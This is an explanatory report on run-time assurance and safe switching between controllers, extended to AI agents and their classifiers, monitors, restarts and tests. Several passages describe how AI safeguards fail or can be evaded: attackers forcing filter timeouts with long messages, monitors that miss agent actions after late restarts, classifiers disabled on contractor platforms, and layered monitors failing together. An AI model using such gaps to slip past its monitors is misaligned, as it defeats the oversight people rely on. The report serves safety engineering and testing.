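The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, which pulls up an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

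### When the switch has to happen

A state is *recoverable* if the backup can keep the system safe from that point on. A system can be unharmed but already in an unrecoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary truck at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its backup brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate:

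15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

If the switch takes half a second, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it starts braking. The monitor must therefore switch when the truck is at least 26.25 metres away. If it waits until the gap is 20 metres, the car starts braking with 12.5 metres left and hits the truck at about 31 km/h, although 20 metres is more than its stopping distance of 18.75 metres.

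The monitor must also allow for the worst thing the capable controller could do during the delay. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, it needs about 30.6 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the system's state can change and how often the monitor checks it.

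A larger margin makes the backup intervene more often when there is no need. To find an acceptable margin for Auto GCAS, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The monitor also has to finish its calculation in time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did most of the calculation for a small robot in advance. The robot's monitor then took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

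### Why two stable controllers can be unstable together

A controller is *stable* if it brings the system back to its intended state after a disturbance. Alternating between two stable controllers can still make errors grow.

Suppose a robot can be to one side of its path, point in the wrong direction, or both. At each step, controller A removes both errors but adds 2 degrees of heading error for every centimetre of sideways error it corrected. Controller B also removes both, but adds 2 centimetres of sideways error for every degree of heading error it corrected. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if the robot alternates between them, starting 1 centimetre off its path, its heading is 2 degrees off after A, it is 4 centimetres off its path after B, its heading is 8 degrees off after A, and it is 16 centimetres off its path after B.

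The remedy is to let each controller run long enough to undo the disruption caused by the switch. Kundu and Chatterjee (2017), in *Stabilizing switching signals*, give the standard condition. Each controller has a measure of how far the system is from its target, a little like stored energy. The condition uses two numbers:

- **λ** (lambda) is the rate at which the active controller reduces its measure. After *t* seconds, the measure is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value.
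- **μ** (mu) is the largest factor by which one controller's measure can exceed the other's in the same state. It limits how much the measure can jump at a switch.

The system is stable if the average time between switches, its *average dwell time*, satisfies:

average dwell time > ln μ ÷ λ

If μ is 4 and λ is 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed ln 4 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. The measure could grow by a factor of 1.47 from one switch to the next if switches came every two seconds (4 × e^−1), but would shrink to 0.54 of its previous value if they came every four seconds (4 × e^−2).

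Because the condition applies to an average, it allows a few rapid switches. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, call the number allowed the *chattering bound*. With a bound of 3 and an average of three seconds between switches, the system could switch at most 13 times in any 30 seconds (3 + 30 ÷ 3). They also show that a minimum time between switches may be safe when every interval must meet it but unsafe when only the average must. The standard condition is conservative, so a system that breaks it may still be stable.

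The condition also assumes that both controllers are stable, which is a bigger problem for Simplex because nobody has verified the capable one. Kundu and Chatterjee give a version for this case. If the measure can grow at 0.5 per second under the capable controller, and that controller is in control for a quarter of the time, the required average rises to about 5.5 seconds. If it is in control for half the time or more, the condition gives no guarantee. A controller that can work only a quarter of the time is not very useful, so in practice safety depends mainly on the monitor switching while the system is still recoverable.

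### Switching back

In an emergency, the monitor can't wait 2.8 seconds before switching to the backup, so the waiting time has to apply to switching back to the capable controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a delivery robot. The capable controller regains control only if the backup has run for a minimum time and the capable controller's next action would keep the robot in the safe region.

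Another precaution is *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. Suppose the backup controller applies the brakes when a car has less than 1 metre to spare beyond its stopping distance. If it released them as soon as the car had 1 metre again, the capable controller might speed up at once, and the brakes could go on and off several times a second. Releasing them only when the car has 8 metres to spare prevents this. Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid switching can wear out machinery and make the ride unpleasant.

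A system is *latched* if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. This kind of condition works when the danger was temporary. But if the capable controller has a fault, it will probably cause the same danger again, so a person should find the cause before returning control to it.

The standby controller may also have misleading information in its memory. Many controllers add up past errors to correct persistent ones. Suppose the backup holds a car at 5 m/s for ten seconds while the standby controller has a target of 15 m/s. By the time the standby controller regains control, it has accumulated a shortfall of 100 metres and may accelerate hard to make it up. Engineers avoid this by continually adjusting its memory to match what the car is doing. In an emergency, however, they should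 not make the backup continue smoothly from the other controller's last command, because that command may be the dangerous one.

Blending the two controllers' commands would also avoid a sudden change, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into the tree.

### Diverting a request to another model

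When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic redirects it to Opus 5, which is less able to help a malicious user, so a bad answer could do less harm. This resembles Simplex, but nobody has proved that Opus 5 will answer safely.

Chatbot users keep receiving text until the switch takes effect. If a model displays 80 words a second and the classifier needs half a second, the user can read or copy up to 40 words before the switch. A service that handles very dangerous topics should hold each part of an answer until the classifier has checked it. For an agent, the switch must happen before the harness sends a tool call.

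Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block, because its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A supplier's document could therefore switch an invoice agent to another model in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's billing guide, programs that use Fable 5 directly switch automatically only if the developer requests it. Otherwise the program receives a refusal, and an agent may stop halfway if its developer did not plan for refusals.

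Repeated diversions could also make an agent alternate between two models that interpret its instructions differently. The dwell-time formula can't give a minimum time here, because nobody has measured λ or μ for such a system. The same precaution still makes sense, and after a diversion the harness can keep the task on one model until the task reaches a natural break. According to Anthropic, users of Opus 5 can instead have the conversation pause when a classifier flags a message.

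People can take a switch into account only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 notified users when it redirected cybersecurity and biology requests, but that another restriction weakened its answers without notice. Anthropic estimated that the unannounced restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Secrecy may make a restriction harder to evade, but an honest user who receives a weakened answer may waste time looking for a mistake in their own work.

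### When a safeguard does not answer

If a filter times out, the service can block the request or let it pass. Engineers call these choices *failing closed* and *failing open*.

Suppose a chat service receives a million requests a day, and its filter fails for ten minutes. About 6,900 requests arrive in that time. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, blocking them all prevents an average of 0.07 harmful answers and refuses almost 6,900 legitimate requests. Blocking is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does at least about 100,000 times as much harm as a refusal. It is therefore worthwhile for a filter that catches requests for help with biological weapons, but probably not for one that catches swearing.

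This calculation assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. If attackers can make the filter time out, for example by sending very long messages, a much larger share of the requests it misses will be harmful.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The harm would be severe or irreversible | Legitimate work stops |
| Pass | The harm would be minor, or blocking would itself endanger someone | Some harmful requests get through |
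| Hold until the filter recovers | The work can wait | Delay, and a backlog afterwards |
| Allow a restricted service | Some work is safe without the filter | Lost features, and another mode to test |

Auto GCAS does not activate if a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. With faulty navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. This is reasonable because a conscious pilot can still fly the aircraft, but it leaves an unconscious pilot without protection.

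A vehicle cannot delay its next command until a slow check finishes, so some designs prepare a fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced *black-box Simplex*, which checks the backup's commands while the system runs, so engineers do not have to verify the backup beforehand. Jäger and colleagues (2026) write in their review that such designs use a stored safe plan if the check times out. The invoice agent could similarly keep a list of suppliers it may pay, up to a small amount, while its filter is down.

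A monitor that starts late causes a similar gap but produces no error message. If it starts 20 seconds after an agent that acts every two seconds, it misses about ten actions at each restart. With 30 restarts a day, it misses about 300 actions, even though it is running more than 99% of the time.

Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring coding agents after a session ends. By then, the company may already have added the agent's code to its software. Such monitoring can help people find and reverse harm, but it happens too late to trigger a switch that would prevent the harm.

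### Safeguards that someone has switched off

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so there were no records that might have revealed the problem.

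Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though staff would not have seen most conversations that the model failed to flag. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

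A regular test would probably have revealed the gap. The company could test every route into the service by sending a request that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if it gets an answer. But it would first need a complete list of routes, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its February risk report.

The best-known case of a disabled safeguard in a self-driving car is the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

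Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, partly because the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands from Uber's system and Volvo's. The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone.

The car was travelling at about 19 m/s and needed about 30 metres to stop with braking of 6 m/s². It first detected Herzberg more than 100 metres away, but she was only about 23 metres away when it identified the emergency. At that braking rate, it could no longer stop in time even without the one-second wait, although braking at once would have reduced the impact. Volvo's system assessed the road independently and might have braked earlier. Uber had a technical reason to avoid two systems braking at once, but it replaced an automatic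 safeguard with a person who had little to do for most of the trip.

Switching off a safeguard can be the right choice. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when pulling up suddenly would be dangerous. Its designers included these exceptions in the requirements and tested them. For a temporary exception, such as maintenance on the invoice agent's filter, the company should name a responsible person, set a time for turning the filter back on, and add a replacement safeguard, such as a clerk who approves each payment. The logs should stay on throughout.

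False alarms also give people a reason to disable a safeguard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. A more sensitive monitor can therefore reduce protection if its false alarms lead people to disable it.

### Safeguards that no longer match the model

Engineers can replace the capable controller in a Simplex system without verifying the safeguards again, because the monitor depends on facts about the vehicle, such as how quickly it can brake. Safeguards for language models, however, often depend on the model they protect against. A classifier that has learned to recognise one model's dangerous answers may miss the same information when a new model words it differently.

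Carlucci and colleagues list this mismatch as a hazard. They would require the developer to detect when a model exceeds what its safeguards can handle, then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model. For example, if an upgrade lets the invoice agent pay 50 suppliers at once but its monitor can check only one payment a second, the harness should limit the agent to one payment a second until the company has a faster monitor.

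A mismatch can also develop slowly. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that the same policies often control the agent, the monitor and the review, so all of them can weaken together. They have not confirmed that this happens in practice.

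### Why layers can fail together

If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their failures are unrelated, both will miss one request in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The correct calculation for any two layers is:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 100. If their failures are independent, about one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. If half of each filter's failures instead happen because one setting turns both filters off, about one in 200 gets past both, roughly 50 times as many. A third filter that depends on the same setting would hardly help.

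*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a presentation by Chambers (2025), a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes a worked example for a self-driving factory vehicle. The example assumes that an error that could cause a collision happens once in ten years, and that the vehicle has four layers of protection.

| Layer | Chance of failure when needed | How it depends on something else |
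|---|---|---|
| Software that detects unusual behaviour | 0.1 | It may share training data with the main AI |
| Remote override | 0.1 | An operator must notice and respond |
| Separate collision avoidance using laser sensors | 0.01 | It uses different sensors and software |
| Wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | An operator must press it |

Multiplying the numbers gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. But if the detection software always fails when the main AI does, it adds no protection, and the result only just meets the target. If one tired operator is also responsible for both the remote override and the stop button, those layers may fail together too. In the worst case, the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. Chambers raises concerns about the shared training data and the operator's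 fatigue, and concludes that analysts cannot assume layers are independent, but the worksheet still multiplies the numbers.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that several layers of defence would be robust enough for groups of AI agents if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Using different models for an agent and its monitor may make their failures less correlated, but the two models can still share training data, a server or a configuration file.

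A transition can make several safety layers fail at once, which is rare in steady operation. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system loses its guarantee if an operating system fault crashes the backup or the monitor. Restarting a server can likewise stop an agent's filter, monitor and log together, even if each has worked reliably for months. At least one layer should therefore run on a separate system, as the invoice agent's spending limit does at the bank.

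## Testing transitions and estimating their risk

A restart that leaves an agent without its filter, monitor and log for 20 seconds may pose a serious or negligible risk, depending on how often the agent restarts, how likely each restart is to go wrong, and how much harm follows.

### A simple model of the risk

The expected harm over a year has two parts, one for steady operation and one for transitions:

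expected harm = (r × T × C) + the sum, over all types of transition, of (n × p × c)

In the first part, *r* is the number of failures per hour of steady operation, *T* is the number of hours and *C* is the average harm from a failure. In the second, *n* is the number of transitions of one type, *p* is the probability that a given one fails and *c* is the average harm when it does.

Suppose the invoice agent runs for 8,000 hours a year with an average of 0.00001 failures per hour, and restarts 500 times a year with a 0.001 chance of failure each time (illustrative figures). The company can expect 0.08 failures a year from steady operation (8,000 × 0.00001) and 0.5 from restarts (500 × 0.001). Restarts therefore account for about 86% of the expected failures.

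A single average for the year would be 0.58 failures in 8,000 hours, or about 0.00007 per hour. This average is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the failures happen at restarts. Halving the failure rate in steady operation would prevent 0.04 failures a year, while halving the failure probability of a restart would prevent 0.25. The average is also a poor basis for a forecast if the number of restarts changes. If the company began restarting the agent 1,000 times a year, it should expect 1.08 failures, but a forecast based on the average would still be 0.58.

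Restarts can fail more often than steady operation but cause a smaller expected loss. A failure in steady operation might cost $50,000, because false payments continue until someone notices, while a failed restart might cost $4,000 through one duplicate payment. With 0.08 failures a year in steady operation and 0.5 failed restarts a year, the expected annual loss is $4,000 from steady operation and $2,000 from restarts.

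### Turning shares of incidents into a rate ratio

Accident statistics often give the share of incidents that happened during transitions. To find out how much riskier an hour of transition is, the analyst also needs the share of time that transitions take. If *s* is the share of incidents and *f* is the share of time:

rate ratio = (s ÷ f) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − f))

If transitions take 5% of the time and cause 50% of the incidents, their hourly incident rate is (0.5 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.95) = 19 times the rate during steady operation. The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

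| Share of time in transitions | Ratio if they cause 25% of incidents | Ratio if they cause 50% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 99 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 4 |

The two incident shares roughly span the range found in broader counts of chemical accidents. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of time spent in transitions for those counts, so anyone who quotes a ratio should state the assumed share of time next to it.

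An hourly ratio is less useful for software, where failures per restart is the better measure. If each of the invoice agent's restarts takes one minute, the agent spends about eight hours a year restarting, and its failure rate during those hours is 6,000 times the steady rate. If engineers cut the restart to 30 seconds and changed nothing else, the ratio would double to 12,000, even though the number of failures would stay the same.

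### Failure per hour and failure on demand

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, uses both kinds of measure. For a protective function needed no more than once a year, designers estimate the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, they estimate dangerous failures per hour. Chambers uses the first measure when he gives the factory vehicle's emergency stop a 0.1 chance of failing on demand.

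A stop command is rarely used, so it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose faults occur at a constant rate *r*, and a test every *t* hours finds and repairs them. The average chance that the command is broken at any given moment is then about r × t ÷ 2. At 0.00001 faults per hour, that chance is about 4% with yearly tests and less than 0.1% with weekly tests.

Frequent testing does not help with failures that the transition itself causes. A stop command can interrupt a payment after it is made but before it is recorded, even if someone tested the command recently. An analyst should therefore estimate the probability of such failures separately from the probability that the command doesn't work, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

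### Faults that appear in the next phase

Engineers use *phased-mission analysis* for systems such as aircraft and spacecraft, whose equipment has different jobs at different times. They divide the mission into phases, list what each phase needs to succeed, and carry the condition of the equipment from one phase to the next. The analysis can therefore account for a fault that arises in a phase where it does no harm and causes a failure later. The bypass of one of Bayer's interlocks was such a fault, because it had no effect until operators opened the feed valve.

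Suppose an agent restarts once a week, and the program that saves its checkpoints breaks about once in 10,000 hours. The agent can keep paying invoices without that program, so nobody notices when it breaks. The chance that it has broken by the time of the restart is 1.7% (168 hours ÷ 10,000 hours). If restoring from a good checkpoint fails 0.1% of the time, the total chance of failure is about 1.8%. A team that tested restores only with freshly saved checkpoints would measure just the 0.1% and underestimate the risk by a factor of 18.

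### How many tests are enough

A series of successful tests gives an upper limit on the failure probability. If *n* independent tests all succeed, the 95% upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 20 restarts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, because if 14% of restarts failed, a run of 20 successes would still happen about one time in 20. To get the bound down to 0.001, the figure in the example, the team needs about 3,000 restarts without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails.

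Published samples of transitions can be very small. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) describes 24 trials on a 6,000 kg robot, in which control returned from the backup to the learned controller eight times. Even if no other attempt failed, eight successes give a 95% upper confidence bound of 31% on the failure rate. The paper also includes a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on assumptions about the robot and its starting state.

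Testing software transitions takes much less time than testing steady operation. At one minute each, 3,000 restarts take 50 hours. Showing with the same confidence that steady operation has fewer than 0.00001 failures per hour would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for a single agent. A company may therefore be able to get better evidence about restarts than about steady operation.

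### Why repeated tests may count for less

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance that another fails. Twenty restarts on the same afternoon, from the same checkpoint and with the same software, are closer to a single test than to 20 independent ones. For example, they would all miss a fault that appears only when a security certificate expires.

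In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), the most complete system recovered in all 300 tests of one comparison, but the tests reused 18 constructed cases. The upper bound on the failure rate would be 1% with 300 independent successes and 15% with 18. The repetitions provide some information, for example about timing, so the appropriate bound is probably between the two.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of tests that share a starting point and *ρ* (rho) is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a team runs 100 restarts from each of 30 checkpoints and ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A team with no failures can't estimate ρ from its results, so it has to assume a value or use more checkpoints.

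Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that risk models should treat AI as a dependent cause of failure instead of assuming independence. For a restart, this means identifying what the agent, its monitor and its backup have in common.

### A test plan

The invoice agent needs at least six kinds of test:

| Test | What the team does | What should happen |
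|---|---|---|
| Interrupt every step | Kills the harness before, during and after each step of a shutdown and restart | After recovery, the company's records match the bank's |
| Lose acknowledgements | Lets the bank make a payment, then delays or drops its reply | The supplier receives one payment, and the harness lists any uncertain outcome |
| Restore old state | Lowers the spending limit, changes a supplier's bank details, then restores an earlier checkpoint | The agent uses the new limit and details |
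| Remove the operator | Leaves a request unanswered, or has the supervisor leave during a handover | The harness holds the payment and alerts a deputy |
| Overload the fallback | Sends the clerk the unpaid invoices of every agent at once | The clerk receives urgent invoices first, and the harness holds the rest |
| Rehearse in production | Stops and restarts one live agent while it handles small invoices | The monitor, log and permissions are in place before the agent acts |

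A restart with ten steps and three interruption points per step has 30 points to test. If a team runs 100 tests at each point and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at each point is about 3%. The combined total of 3,000 tests does not lower that bound to 0.1% for every point. The team should run more tests at the most dangerous points, such as the moment between sending a payment and recording it.

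Tests with deliberate interruptions also measure only part of *p*. If 2% of restarts are interrupted in ordinary use, and 5% of those interruptions lead to a wrong payment, the probability of a wrong payment is 0.001 per restart (0.02 × 0.05). The tests can estimate the 5%, but the 2% has to come from operating records.

The team has to confirm that each fault occurred, because a test in which it never happened would otherwise look like a successful recovery. Xu's first round included 500 tests of a lost or delayed response on each of two computers, but Xu could not verify that the fault had occurred in any of them. Xu had to run a new set of tests with a record of every injected fault.

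Testers should determine results from the affected service. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) classifies outcomes from the service's stored data, not from the agent's final message. Its categories distinguish safe aborts and safe referrals to a person from unsafe actions and from unresolved outcomes. This distinction matters because an agent that stops and asks for help may have done the right thing without completing its task.

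A restore test should first check the restored state without letting the agent act. *Relic* (2026) calls this a zero-step resume, and its system refuses to continue if the saved plan, model or resource limits do not match. *SecondChance* starts every trial from a fresh restoration, so leftovers from one trial cannot affect the next. If the software rejects the restored history before the model can act, the benchmark counts this as a failure to recover and reports it separately.

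The scenarios that Mascherona and colleagues list for nuclear plants are a useful starting point for tests with a missing or unprepared operator. They include a person who hands control to the machine despite a warning, and a machine that does not take over from an inactive person. Most takeover experiments study handovers in the opposite direction, from machine to person.

Rehearsals in production can reveal differences between the test system and the real one, such as a missing permission. They also carry risk, since 52 weekly restarts, each with a failure probability of 0.001, would add about 0.05 failures a year. The company can limit the harm by choosing a quiet hour, using small invoices and deciding beforehand when to abandon the exercise. An agent that already restarts 500 times a year needs few extra restarts if the harness compares its records with the bank's after each restart.

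### What fault-injection studies cover

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. Most fault-injection tools published for agents in 2026 disrupt what a running agent receives. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists eight faults, including timeouts, rate limits and outdated data. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven, such as unavailable tools and contradictory evidence. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes endless loops and calls to the wrong tool. None of these faults is a shutdown, a restart or a change of operator.

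*AgentCheck* (2026) tests agents by altering their tools' responses in twelve ways. On average, the five agents it tested passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned poor data. These results can be relevant to transitions. An agent restored from an old checkpoint is in a similar position to one given poor data, because outdated records do not produce an error message.

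Two other papers disrupt messages between agents, which is closer to a handover. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can cause faults when one agent sends a message or another receives it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on these communication faults.

Xu's study covers stops and restarts most directly. Its ten types of fault include crashes before and after an action, lost responses, pauses, hard stops and repeated requests. Xu replayed 96 responses that two models had given in 24 constructed cases through different versions of a harness, with 7,513 tests on each computer. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing a case's status.

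The most complete version of the harness kept a log of actions, used idempotency keys and checked with the service after a crash. It repeated no actions in 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, while each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117. When Xu turned off only the check with the service, the harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 tests with a crash after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A restart therefore requires a way to establish whether an action happened, as well as a way to prevent duplicates.

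The rates depend on the mix of actions tested. In the new tests with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated an action in 66 of 100 cases. They repeated every alert and ticket update, but no change of case status, because the service rejected a second change.

The complete version handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. When Xu made its evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the harness did not mark an action as complete without that evidence. This rule is reasonable for payments, but a company that adopts it needs staff to deal with the unresolved actions.

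Xu's results and the experiments on cancelled runs, restored checkpoints and delayed payments provide a fair amount of laboratory evidence about stops and restarts. None of these fault-injection studies involves changing the human operator partway through a task.

### What a completion score can hide

Many benchmarks for agents record mainly whether the agent completed its task, so they can count paying an invoice twice as a success. In Xu's tests, a repeated ticket update could leave the ticket in the same state as a single update, so a check of the final result would have missed the repetition.

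Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, injected faults into 450 runs, basing them on problem reports from 1,774 public collections of tools. Depending on the model and framework, agents still completed 88% to 97% of the runs, compared with 95% to 100% without faults. But the average score for task quality, as judged by another model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, with unfinished runs scored as zero. The fall was almost as large among completed runs alone.

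This experiment did not include transitions, and its choice of faults may explain why similar studies overlook them. Of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected, 91% were permanent and less than 1% were brief, because people mostly report problems they can reproduce. A fault that occurs only when a restart coincides with a payment is hard to reproduce, so it will seldom appear in such reports.

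Completion scores can also lead people to blame the wrong component. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a text search of the logs from 58 failed runs of one system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A benchmark would only mark the answer wrong, and the existing labels mostly listed a different agent as the cause.

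The same study traced only five of 95 failures to recovery, termination or handover. Its benchmark tasks gave agents few occasions to restart or hand over, so the low count is weak evidence that transitions are safe.

### What the standards require

The international standards for AI in safety functions contain useful principles about transitions but few specific requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Its text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Like Simplex, it provides for a switch from an AI component to a simpler backup while the system can still reach a safe state. Its examples of statistically sound testing include repeating the final on-site test of a safety stop to show that the relevant measurements stay within a set limit. For a function that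 detects people, it bases the size and coverage of the test database on target failure rates and confidence intervals. It has no clause on restarting a system or returning control to the AI component.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN, says the first part will set requirements for processes, methods and architectures, but its summary does not mention transitions. The comment period on a draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the standard as under development.

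ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers testing, measures to control failures, and the evidence for a safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers must check the AI system against its own safety requirements and again as part of the wider system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for its AI component. However, nobody has done this for Level 3 cars. A takeover makes the division especially difficult because its success depends on both the car and the driver.

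*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding a four-level rating of a vehicle's fallbacks to the risk assessment in the main road-vehicle safety standard. This would make fallbacks more visible, but a rating in words cannot replace a failure probability.

The most relevant document is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It has separate clauses on taking control, releasing it, uncertainty during a transfer and testing. It also classifies any uncertain state as unsafe. By that definition, the invoice agent is not in a safe state while a payment remains unconfirmed, even if the harness has listed the payment. This rule is stricter than one that allows uncertain outcomes as long as they are listed, and it may be too strict for a payment that can safely wait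 until morning.

### Questions for a reviewer

Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intellegence and Functional Safety*, suggest asking how fast and how often a handover can happen, whether it could overwhelm the safety system, and whether the transition itself can cause a failure. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may change how often it needs its safeguards, so the evidence can expire. A reviewer of the invoice agent should be able to answer these questions from the evidence:

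1. Which transitions can occur, including crashes, and how many of each happened last year?
2. What is the failure probability for each type, with its upper bound, and how much harm would a failure cause?
3. How many of the tests were independent, and which checkpoints, software versions or services did they share?
4. Did the team interrupt every step, and does a record confirm that each fault occurred?
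5. Did the team judge the results from the bank's records or from the agent's own report?
6. Which faults could remain hidden until the next stop or restart, and when did someone last check for them?
7. How long can a handover take, and how many can happen at once before the clerk or backup falls behind?
8. What happens if the operator does not respond, or if the same fault disables the agent and its monitor?
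9. How many tests ended with an unresolved outcome, and who would deal with one in practice?
10. Which changes to the model, harness, permissions or workload would require the team to repeat the tests?
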